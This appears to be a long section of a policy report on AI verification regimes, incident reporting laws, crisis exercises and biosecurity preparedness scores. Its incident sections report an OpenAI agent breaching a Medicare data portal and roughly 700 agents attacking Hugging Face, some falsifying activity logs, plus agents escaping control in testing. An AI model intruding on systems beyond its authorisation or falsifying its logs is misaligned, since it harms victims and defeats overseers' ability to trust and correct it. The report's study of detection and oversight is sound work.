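No international verification regime for AI exists, but researchers have proposed many. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compared several kinds of agreement and asked which ones states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious work:

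| Agreement | Today | After five years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share specialised AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
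| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

These judgments rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many small data centres. They are discouraging for anyone worried about catastrophes, because the agreements that states can already verify are mostly about sharing, while verifying agreements that would restrain a dangerous project still requires years of preparation.

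Nearly all proposals for restraint focus on chips, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They divide verification into four parts. Two concern activities that a state has declared: confirming that AI models and their outputs were produced as the state claims, and confirming that the models have the required properties, such as a safe result on a test. The other two concern undeclared activities: accounting for all use of known data centres, and making sure there are no hidden ones.

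Counting chips is an indirect way to check whether anyone is developing dangerous AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a ban on dangerous AI itself would be impossible to verify, since nobody understands the dangers well enough to define it. It instead proposes verifying that chips are not in use for large training runs. A regime could therefore detect every large training run and still miss a dangerous model trained with few chips. Nuclear safeguards are less exposed to this problem, because better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed to train a model but not the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

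The proposals also differ in how strict they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have inspectors continuously verify how chips are used at declared sites, and would require owners to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. Daley considers a milder bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor them. Each side would get warning, but neither would have to stop. This bargain assumes that both sides want warning, and Daley accepts that a country expecting a decisive lead would have little reason to sign.

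### Which parts exist

Coverage is the least developed part. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to locate data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. That share is too small to reassure anyone that violations would be caught, although Epoch AI looked only for large sites and a government could certainly find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but a chip's owner is easier to identify than its location.

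Koopmanschap and Barten also examined eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only five protect whistleblowers. The proposals give more attention to watching declared sites than to finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail first if dangerous AI came to need fewer chips, but they expect governments could track new chips, since only a handful of companies make the advanced ones.

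*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres as possible now, although they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also reports an earlier judgment that the most demanding form of audit, which includes short-notice visits and dismantling sample chips, is not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that officials enforcing export controls could check where exported chips have gone, for example by directing a live video tour of a data centre, and use the experience to prepare for wider agreements.

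It is much harder to know what a chip is doing than where it is. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested one method in a laboratory by measuring the electric current drawn by a single AI chip. A monitor trained on the current pattern of permitted work raised an alarm when the pattern changed. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

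These are excellent results, but they come from one chip and a small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the monitor. The method also fails if the recording of permitted work is wrong. At the same rate of false alarms, a data centre with 1,000 chips would produce more than 100 every hour. Analysts might solve this by ignoring isolated alarms, since a large training run would use many chips at once, but this would need testing.

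Tests of declared models have advanced further, because they can use commercial technology. Confidential computing lets a chip run agreed code on private data and reveal only the result, so an evaluator can test a model without seeing its inner workings or showing the developer the questions. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute that used an open model in place of Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later trial on a commercial model from Google DeepMind. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on such evaluations.

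In these trials the developers wanted to cooperate. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers confidential computing probably good enough for ordinary commercial models but doubts that present versions would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. He suggests a neutral data centre, overseen by both sides, where a state could prove what it had computed without revealing the details, but nobody has built one. A successful test of a declared model also doesn't show whether its developer has another, undeclared model.

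Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three depend on people and could begin with little preparation: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The other three depend on security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade these technical layers until much more research is done.

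The layers of verification that rely on people reporting violations would work best against large projects. If each of 200 people who knew of a violation had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. Even with a large project, the wait can be long. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme, and the decisive defector came after more than a decade.

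Some American officials think verification is hopeless. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of China in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Harack and colleagues agree that states cannot today verify rules on what happens inside data centres, but they do not think this has to remain true. Governments can find out who is right only by funding the research. The United States and China agreed in September to open a dialogue on AI, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants them to use it to prepare verification measures. In November a group of Chinese and Western researchers set out three approaches that both countries might accept, based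 on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure, but cautioned that these mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026).

Technical progress may not make agreement easier. Daley argues that better AI analysis would let inspectors detect more violations from the same records but also infer more secrets from them. States might then share fewer records, which would leave more doubt, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Confidential computing is meant to break this cycle, so whether it can resist a major power is probably the most important technical uncertainty in the field.

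### Hazard or resilience?

Verification is awkward to classify because it deters violations as well as detecting them. Deterrence clearly belongs on the hazard side under the rule that anything changing the chance or strength of a shock goes there. Detection also belongs there if it stops a forbidden project before the project does any harm.

Suppose that, without verification, a state would have a 10 per cent chance of starting a forbidden programme in the next decade. With verification, fear of discovery lowers this to 4 per cent, and inspectors would catch 65 per cent of programmes in time to stop them. The chance of a completed programme is then 4 per cent × 0.35, or 1.4 per cent. That figure already includes the inspectors' work, so crediting them again under resilience would count their effect twice, as in the earlier example of laboratory inspections.

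Assessors could measure only the 65 per cent in this example. The IAEA regards deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify, though it expects deterrence to grow as its ability to detect violations improves. An assessment should therefore report the probability of detection from tests, give the deterrent effect as a range, and place both on the hazard side.

The number of days of warning that a regime provides is an indicator of resilience. If a country declares in March that it will finish training a powerful model in September, its neighbours have six months to repair their software and prepare their emergency services. The declaration does not make the model any less dangerous, but it reduces the harm that a given failure or attack would cause.

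A crisis can also disable a verification regime. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran then restricted the IAEA's access. The agency estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at the time of the attacks, which is more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month, but five months after the attacks inspectors still had not been able to verify where it was.

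## What shows that warnings would be reported and answered in time?

A warning limits harm only if it reaches someone who can act on it while there is still time. Somebody has to notice the event and notify the responsible body. An official then has to decide what to do, staff have to contain the harm, and the institution has to correct whatever went wrong. Assessors can measure each step by how long it takes or by how often it succeeds:

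| Step | Time-based indicator | Count-based indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Time from the event until anyone notices it | Share of planted test events that staff notice |
| Notification | Time from noticing until the responsible body reads the report | Share of reports that arrive by the deadline |
| Decision | Time from reading the report until an official with authority chooses a response | Share of test reports that reach the right official |
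| Containment | Time from the decision until the harm stops | Share of reported flaws that maintainers fix within 90 days |
| Learning | Time until the institution corrects the cause | Share of corrections that a later test confirms |

Time-based indicators leave out events that nobody notices, because those events have no detection time. Suppose a regulator takes two days to find each of ten incidents and never finds another 40. Its average detection time is two days, which looks excellent even though it missed four in five incidents. Assessors therefore also need to count detected and missed events. Planted tests are the best source of these counts because the assessor knows how many events there were to find.

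### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Documents tabled in parliament give unusually exact dates for what followed, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out:

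| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
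| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials have heard | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI accounts for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. The email reporting the breach went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours.

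The government's nine days were far fewer than OpenAI's 83, but would be far too long in a faster emergency. If the warning had been about a virus whose cases doubled every three days, cases would have grown eightfold between the email's arrival and the day the prime minister's office heard of it.

Australia's own systems did not detect the Medicare breach. Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators would examine why government systems had missed it (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, 2026).

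The breach did little damage. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The limited damage makes the case more useful as an indicator, because it shows how the warning system performed without a disaster having to occur first.

An assessor could have suspected a problem beforehand. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25, Services Australia reported 165 serious data breaches to the privacy regulator and sent 117 of the reports 50 or more days after learning of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Those figures measure how quickly the agency notified others, not how quickly it read its own inbox, but an agency that is habitually late in reporting breaches is a reasonable candidate for a test of how promptly it reads incoming messages.

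Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and notifies affected parties before it has all the facts. The company reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than the earlier 83 days, but it is only one case, and the company was under intense scrutiny at the time.

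### What the reporting laws require

Australia had no law requiring AI companies to report such incidents, and its government is now considering one. The European Union and California already require reporting, and New York will from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets a general duty, and a voluntary code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adds deadlines. The details for California come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the state's law, and those for New York's RAISE Act from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

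| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same as California |
| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
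| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Same as California |
| How soon | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
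| Near misses | No separate duty | Only some deception | Only some deception |

Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU also has rules for makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide who gets a job or a visa. Those rules won't help much for a while, because the EU has postponed the main ones to December 2027 and August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

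New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but the definition of an incident matters more. Under both state laws, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, the developer would not normally have to report it. The law originally proposed in California was broader, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

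The attack on Hugging Face in summer 2026 showed the effect of that choice. About 700 OpenAI agents took part, and some falsified parts of their activity logs. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services nevertheless told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Deception of a developer is reportable only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such an attack fits better under the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, although lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to models still in testing.

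This gap is serious because institutions must learn about catastrophes mainly from near misses. An indicator that recorded only whether California had a law on AI incidents would have read "yes" throughout the summer, while the state's reporting system received nothing it was entitled to about the most alarming incident of the year. Chen reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) that OpenAI itself asked the state in August to amend the law and expand its safeguards.

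A high threshold has some justification, because trivial reports could easily overwhelm a small office. The Office of Emergency Services also said that lawmakers did not intend SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But a legislature could still cover near misses by requiring a short report whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to an outside computer system, whether or not anyone is hurt. This rule would cover both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches.

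It also matters when the deadline starts. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents never has to report any. New York's 72 hours can begin earlier, when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief, but that also depends on the developer looking. If the deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August under New York's rule and 27 August under California's, but neither rule would have covered the 54 days before 12 August.

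Neither state law would have guaranteed that Australia was notified, because developers report to the state rather than to the victim. New York's office may choose to pass reports to other governments. California's law lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients, but no foreign government. An assessor in any other country should therefore ask which reports that country's officials would receive, and from whom.

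Companies may also report less if reports lead to punishment. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, using the company's own disclosures as part of its evidence, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state had good reason to use them, but another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to disclose. American aviation addresses this problem with a confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, and the system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. This arrangement would be harder to copy for AI, because a few large companies would benefit most from any leniency.

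### When reports outrun repairs

A report helps only if someone acts on it, and a good detection system can produce more reports than the people responsible can handle. Anthropic's Glasswing programme uses AI to find flaws in software so that maintainers can repair them before attackers find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covered a critical review of the programme's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4 per cent of the total had a recorded fix.

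That percentage somewhat exaggerates the failure, because some reports were recent, some flaws were probably minor, and the ledger may not yet show every repair. A fairer indicator would be the share of severe flaws reported in a given month that had a fix 90 days later. But even if maintainers repaired 200 flaws a month and nobody reported another, they would need about two years to clear the backlog of 4,866.

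Backlogs also build up faster than one might expect. In a simple model of a queue, where reports arrive at random and one team handles them in turn, the average time from a report's arrival to its resolution is

*W* = 1 / (*c* − *a*)

where *c* is the number of reports the team can handle per month and *a* is the average number that arrive. A team that can handle 100 a month takes about a day and a half per report when 80 arrive, six days when 95 arrive and a month when 99 arrive. At 100 or more, the delay grows without limit.

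A team working at 80 per cent of its capacity responds quickly and shows little sign of how close it is to failing, so its average response time in a quiet year is a poor indicator of resilience. Assessors could instead send the team several times its usual volume of test reports for a day and check whether it still picks out the dangerous ones.

When there are too many reports to handle, sorting them by urgency helps more than speed alone. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out California's law, treats the sorting of incident information as one of the early design decisions that will shape for years how the state manages AI risk.

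### Does a rising count mean more danger?

The number of reports in a year depends on how many incidents happened, how many of them somebody detected, and how many of those somebody reported:

*R* = *N* × *d* × *r*

Here *N* is the number of incidents, *d* is the share detected and *r* is the share of detected incidents that are reported. Suppose there are 100 incidents in the first year, with 40 per cent detected and half of those reported. The official count is 20. If detection rises to 80 per cent and reporting to 75 per cent in the second year, the count rises to 60 with the same number of incidents. The count would also be 60 if detection and reporting stayed the same and the number of incidents tripled.

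A rise in reports can mean that institutions have become better at reporting or that accidents have become more common. An index that treated more reports as a sign of weakness would penalise a country for improving its reporting system, while treating them as a sign of strength would reward it for having more accidents.

OpenAI's disclosures are ambiguous in the same way. By the time Kwon testified in Australia, the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It was also searching much harder than before, spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data. The notifications may reflect the search more than any recent change in how the agents behaved, and many of the incidents could be months old.

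Services Australia's figures are harder to interpret. The agency attributed seven notifiable breaches to malicious or criminal actions in 2022–23 and 82 in 2024–25, and officials said that most involved customers who had given their passwords to impostors. Fraud may well have increased, but the agency often reported breaches so late that some of the year-to-year change could reflect the timing of its reports.

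Assessors can narrow the possibilities by collecting more data than the total count. Dating incidents by when they happened removes the effect of late reports. Dividing by the amount of activity, such as the number of hours that agents ran, adjusts for growth in use. The share of planted test incidents that staff detect and report directly estimates *d* × *r*, and dividing the official count by that share estimates *N*.

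### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

If planted tests are unavailable, an assessor can compare two lists of the same kind of incident. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose an official system contains 60 incidents, an independent database contains 50, and 20 appear in both. The official system has found 20 of the database's 50, or 40 per cent. If the database is a fair sample of all incidents, the official system has also found about 40 per cent of the total, and its 60 reports imply a total of 150:

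*N* = (60 × 50) / 20 = 150

The two lists together contain 90 different incidents, so the estimate implies that another 60 are on neither. With numbers this small, chance alone gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 110 to 190 for the total, or official coverage of about 32 to 55 per cent.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not change an incident's chance of being on the other. But a newspaper story may prompt both a company's official report and a database entry, and spectacular incidents are more likely to reach any list. Both effects increase the overlap and make official coverage look better than it is. If the overlap were 30, the estimated total would be 100 and the estimated coverage 60 per cent. If companies that report incidents confidentially also keep them out of the press, the overlap shrinks and coverage looks worse than it is.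 An overlap of 10 would give an estimated total of 300 and coverage of 20 per cent.

In the OpenAI case, the available lists of incidents were far from independent. California says that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. Comparing OpenAI's published list with the researchers' list would not have given a reliable estimate of the total, because much of what outsiders knew came through OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack with access that the company granted. They could examine only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier. An incident outside that window could easily be missing from both lists, and the overlap between them would not reveal it.

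A third source, such as reports from victims or whistleblowers, would let analysts check whether two of the lists overlap more than expected. Analysts also need enough detail to recognise the same incident on different lists. California and New York will publish only anonymised annual totals and exempt the underlying reports from public records requests, so outsiders will not be able to match the reports. The state offices could do the matching themselves and publish the estimated coverage without revealing any company's secrets.

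### What pandemic exercises found

Governments rehearse their responses to emergencies because real ones are rare. In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. More than 950 people took part, including ministers, hospital managers and local emergency planners. The exercise began in the seventh week of the simulated outbreak, when the virus was already widespread. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and raised doubts about whether social care could absorb the patients hospitals would need to discharge.

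The COVID-19 pandemic confirmed that doubt. Between mid-March and mid-April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes, many without a test for the virus, and death rates in care homes were very high. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations.

Crimson Contagion, an American exercise, ended in August 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared. Federal agencies and 12 states practiced responding to a hypothetical influenza virus from China that would kill 586,000 Americans. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, states did not know how to request equipment, and the country could not make enough protective masks. All three problems recurred in spring 2020.

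Both exercises correctly identified weaknesses, but only in the parts of the response that they tested. Cygnus began with the virus already widespread, so it did not test whether Britain could trace contacts or contain the first cases, and these turned out to be among Britain's worst failures. Both governments also failed to correct weaknesses that the exercises had revealed. An exercise can be good evidence of poor coping capacity when it is held and, if the same weaknesses remain several years later, of poor adaptive capacity as well.

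Marking a recommendation as complete is weak evidence that anyone has fixed the problem. In September 2023, an internal audit recommended that Services Australia set up a central register of suspected data breaches. The agency reported the audit's recommendations closed the following month, but the national auditor had not verified that it carried them out. Between July 2019 and June 2025, the agency processed only 27 per cent of its confirmed breaches in the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, although its performance improved in the following months.

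### What AI exercises have found

The most informative recent AI exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played Cabinet members in a cyber crisis. In the first part, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed, for large-scale attacks. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer but had no such leverage over the new model.

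In exercises whose findings Shamir and colleagues published on 1 July 2026, officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as a crisis. They could not decide what to protect first because they had no baseline assessment of which critical systems were most exposed. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. The Medicare breach is a real example of this dependence on developers. It happened twelve days before the findings were published, and the Australian government heard about it from the developer ten weeks after publication.

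American exercises have reached similar conclusions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on simulated meetings of the National Security Council's most senior members. Participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, stronger critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a crisis that combined AI with biology. The capabilities proposed included better biological surveillance and early warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company and had to coordinate a response across government departments.

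These exercises are better evidence of what is missing than of how well anyone would respond. Observers see a failure directly when officials stall because they have no agreed threshold, whereas participants who later say they would like better surveillance are giving an informed opinion. Officials playing Cabinet members also don't have to find the right telephone number, persuade a real company to answer or get a lawyer's approval at night.

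### When an exercise counts as evidence

For some exercises, outsiders can learn only that they took place. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought government and industry together at Microsoft's offices in Virginia to rehearse an AI security incident. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) notes that the agency did not disclose the scenario, which is standard practice. Secrecy may be sensible, and the participants may have learned a great deal, but an outsider who doesn't know what they attempted or how they did can count the exercise only as a structural indicator, like the existence of a plan. Countries' scores for holding exercises were only weakly related to their COVID-19 deaths.

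An exercise is evidence of performance if the participants could have failed and observers recorded whether they did. Participants should be the people who would do the job in an emergency, and they should use their usual equipment and not know the scenario in advance. Observers should set the standard beforehand, such as isolating an infected network within four hours, and record the times. The organisers should publish the failures, or at least show them to an independent auditor, and repeat the exercise after the institution has tried to correct them.

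In a simple test, an assessor could send a harmless, specially marked warning to a government agency's public security inbox at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, the time OpenAI's email arrived, and measure how long it took to reach someone with the authority to shut down the affected system. The assessor could then repeat the test on a public holiday, with 500 other messages in the inbox.

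## How is preparedness for biological catastrophes scored?

Few governments publish the full results of exercises like Cygnus, so comparisons between countries usually rely on one of three scoring systems. Two come from the World Health Organization (WHO) and are based on the International Health Regulations, a treaty that requires 196 states to maintain the capacity to detect, report and respond to health emergencies. Governments score themselves every year, and they can also invite outside experts to score them in a Joint External Evaluation. The third system is the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, runs with university and research partners.

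| | Annual self-report | Joint External Evaluation | GHS Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scores | The government | The government, then a team of international experts | Researchers at an Economist Group company |
| Evidence | Officials' own assessment | Documents, site visits and meetings | Published sources only |
| Scale | Levels 1 to 5, converted to percentages | Levels 1 to 5 | 0 to 100, mostly from yes-or-no questions |
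| Size | 35 indicators | 56 indicators | 171 questions in 37 indicators |
| How often | Every year, compulsory | Every four to five years, voluntary | 2019 and 2021; Africa only in 2026 |

### One laboratory rule, three scores

Suppose a country's national laboratories all follow official biosafety guidelines, which are meant to prevent accidental infections and leaks. The guidelines are voluntary, and smaller laboratories ignore them. A biosafety law is still in draft, and officials have only begun to list which laboratories hold dangerous pathogens.

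For the annual self-report, officials choose the level from 1 to 5 that best describes their country. In WHO's *State Party Self-assessment annual reporting tool* (2021), level 1 for laboratory biosafety means that guidelines or regulations are still under development. Level 3 means that all national laboratories follow them, and level 5 adds regular testing, updating and oversight. WHO converts each level to a percentage, so a country at level 3 scores 60 per cent, and a country at level 1 scores 20 per cent without having finished any guidelines. WHO then averages the biosafety score with four other laboratory indicators, and the result is one of 15 capacity scores in the country's overall average. Rising from level 1 to level 5 in biosafety would therefore add only about one percentage point to that overall average.

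According to WHO, the global average in countries' 2024 self-reports was 64 per cent, and China scored 94. WHO reviews the reports but does not send anyone to check the laboratories, so a high score could reflect strong institutions or officials who rated their own country generously.

The same country would probably get 2 out of 5 for biosafety in a Joint External Evaluation. The government first evaluates itself, and then a team of foreign experts examines its documents and visits selected sites. Under WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* (2022), a country reaches a level only if it meets all the requirements for that level and the levels below. Level 3 for biosafety requires an inventory of dangerous pathogens and a legal framework that are both nearly finished, and this country has neither.

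Outside experts make the result more credible, but they settle each score by consensus with their hosts, who volunteered for the evaluation and may hope to use it to attract donors. The levels are also open to interpretation. Level 4 means sustainable for a few years on the general scale, but "developed, but not sustainable" on the biosafety item. Two teams could reasonably give different scores to a country with secure funding for three years.

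On the GHS Index, the country would score zero for biosafety. Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021) has three questions on biosafety: whether a country has biosafety legislation or regulations, whether an agency enforces them, and whether the country requires standard training. A yes scores 1 and a no scores 0. If parliament passed the draft law, the biosafety score would rise from 0 to 25. Biosafety is one of six equally weighted indicators in the prevention category, which is one of six equally weighted categories, so the overall score would rise by about 0.7 points.

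The same facts score 60 per cent in the self-report, 2 out of 5 in the external evaluation, and 0 out of 100 in the GHS Index. Each score is defensible, because the self-report covers practice in national laboratories, the external evaluation covers the completeness of the national system, and the GHS Index covers published legal requirements. Comparisons between two countries should therefore use scores from the same scoring system.

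The GHS Index relies on published evidence, so outsiders can check every answer, but a country that keeps its biosecurity rules secret will score too low. Economist Impact invited all 195 governments to correct their preliminary results in 2021, and only 19 replied. The index also leaves out how long officials take to respond to an emergency, which is among the most useful things to know, because published sources rarely include it.

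### What changed by 2026

The International Health Regulations have changed more recently than the WHO tools used to score countries against them. WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2025) reports that Laos had its second external evaluation with the 2022 edition of the scoring tool. Amendments to the Regulations took effect in September 2025, and WHO's members noted a report on implementation in May 2026. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, complained that the report was fragmented and asked which capacities had improved that year.

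The latest global edition of the GHS Index is from 2021. Its 2026 edition covers 54 African countries, with data from June 2025 to January 2026. It has 190 questions, including ones on wastewater testing and climate change, and does not rank countries. GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) puts the average African score at 41.5, up from 32.4 in 2021, and warns that the data may not fully reflect recent cuts in foreign aid.

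These scores are not comparable with the global ones, even for the same country. For numerical items, the index places each country between the lowest and highest values in the group:

Score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

A country's score depends on which countries it is compared with. A country with 10 veterinarians per 100,000 people would score 10 if values worldwide ranged from 0 to 100, but 50 if it were compared only with African countries and their values ranged from 0 to 20. GHS Index's *Methodology* (2026) explains that the researchers recalculated the 2019 and 2021 scores using only the African countries, so comparisons over time within Africa remain valid.

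### A preparedness score that includes risk

One of the six GHS categories, "risk environment", makes up a sixth of the total score and covers conditions that a health ministry mostly cannot control. These include armed conflict, social unrest, international tensions, literacy, public confidence in government, roads, power supply, urbanisation, natural disasters and access to clean water. A higher score means a safer environment.

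Suppose two countries each score 60 in the other five categories. One is peaceful and scores 90 for its risk environment, while the other has hostile neighbours and frequent floods and scores 30. Their overall scores are 65 and 55, although their laboratories, plans and hospitals are equally good. A threat of war from a neighbour would lower the first country's preparedness score even if its laboratories, plans and hospitals stayed the same.

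The African results show the same effect on a smaller scale. The average risk environment score fell by 1.7 points between 2021 and 2026, while the overall score rose by 9.1. The other five categories must therefore have risen by an average of about 11.3 points, so the overall score understates African governments' gains in those categories.

There are good reasons to measure these conditions. A distrusted government may be unable to use its laboratories and plans. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, found that the risk category was more closely associated with pandemic deaths than the overall score. But a variable can help predict deaths without being a form of preparedness. Distrust is a vulnerability, government effectiveness is general state capacity, and an earthquake is a different hazard.

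Some of the index's other questions also make the score depend on hazard. In the 2021 edition, a country earned a point for holding a biological exercise in the past year or for activating its emergency plan in a real outbreak. It earned another for reporting a potential international health emergency to WHO in the past two years, so an outbreak could raise its preparedness score. The whole prevention category also reflects hazard if its measures make a release less likely. The detection, response and health system categories come closest to measuring coping capacity, and an assessor of resilience should use them separately from the overall score.

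### Indicators for engineered biology

Most of the existing questions about engineered pathogens are structural indicators. Researchers have proposed or tried out performance indicators for the same subjects, but no scoring system collects them regularly for every country:

| Subject | What the scores measure | Performance indicator, proposed or in limited use |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis | Whether the law requires screening (GHS) | Share of orders screened; share of dangerous test orders refused |
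| Dangerous research | Whether a law and an agency oversee it (GHS) | Share of risky projects that reviewers change or reject |
| Laboratory safety | Rules, enforcement and training (all three) | Accidents per laboratory per year |
| Unknown pathogens | Laboratory methods and testing plans (self-report and GHS) | Number of people infected before detection |
| Countermeasures | Approval procedures, stockpiles and plans (GHS) | Days until a tested product is available in quantity |

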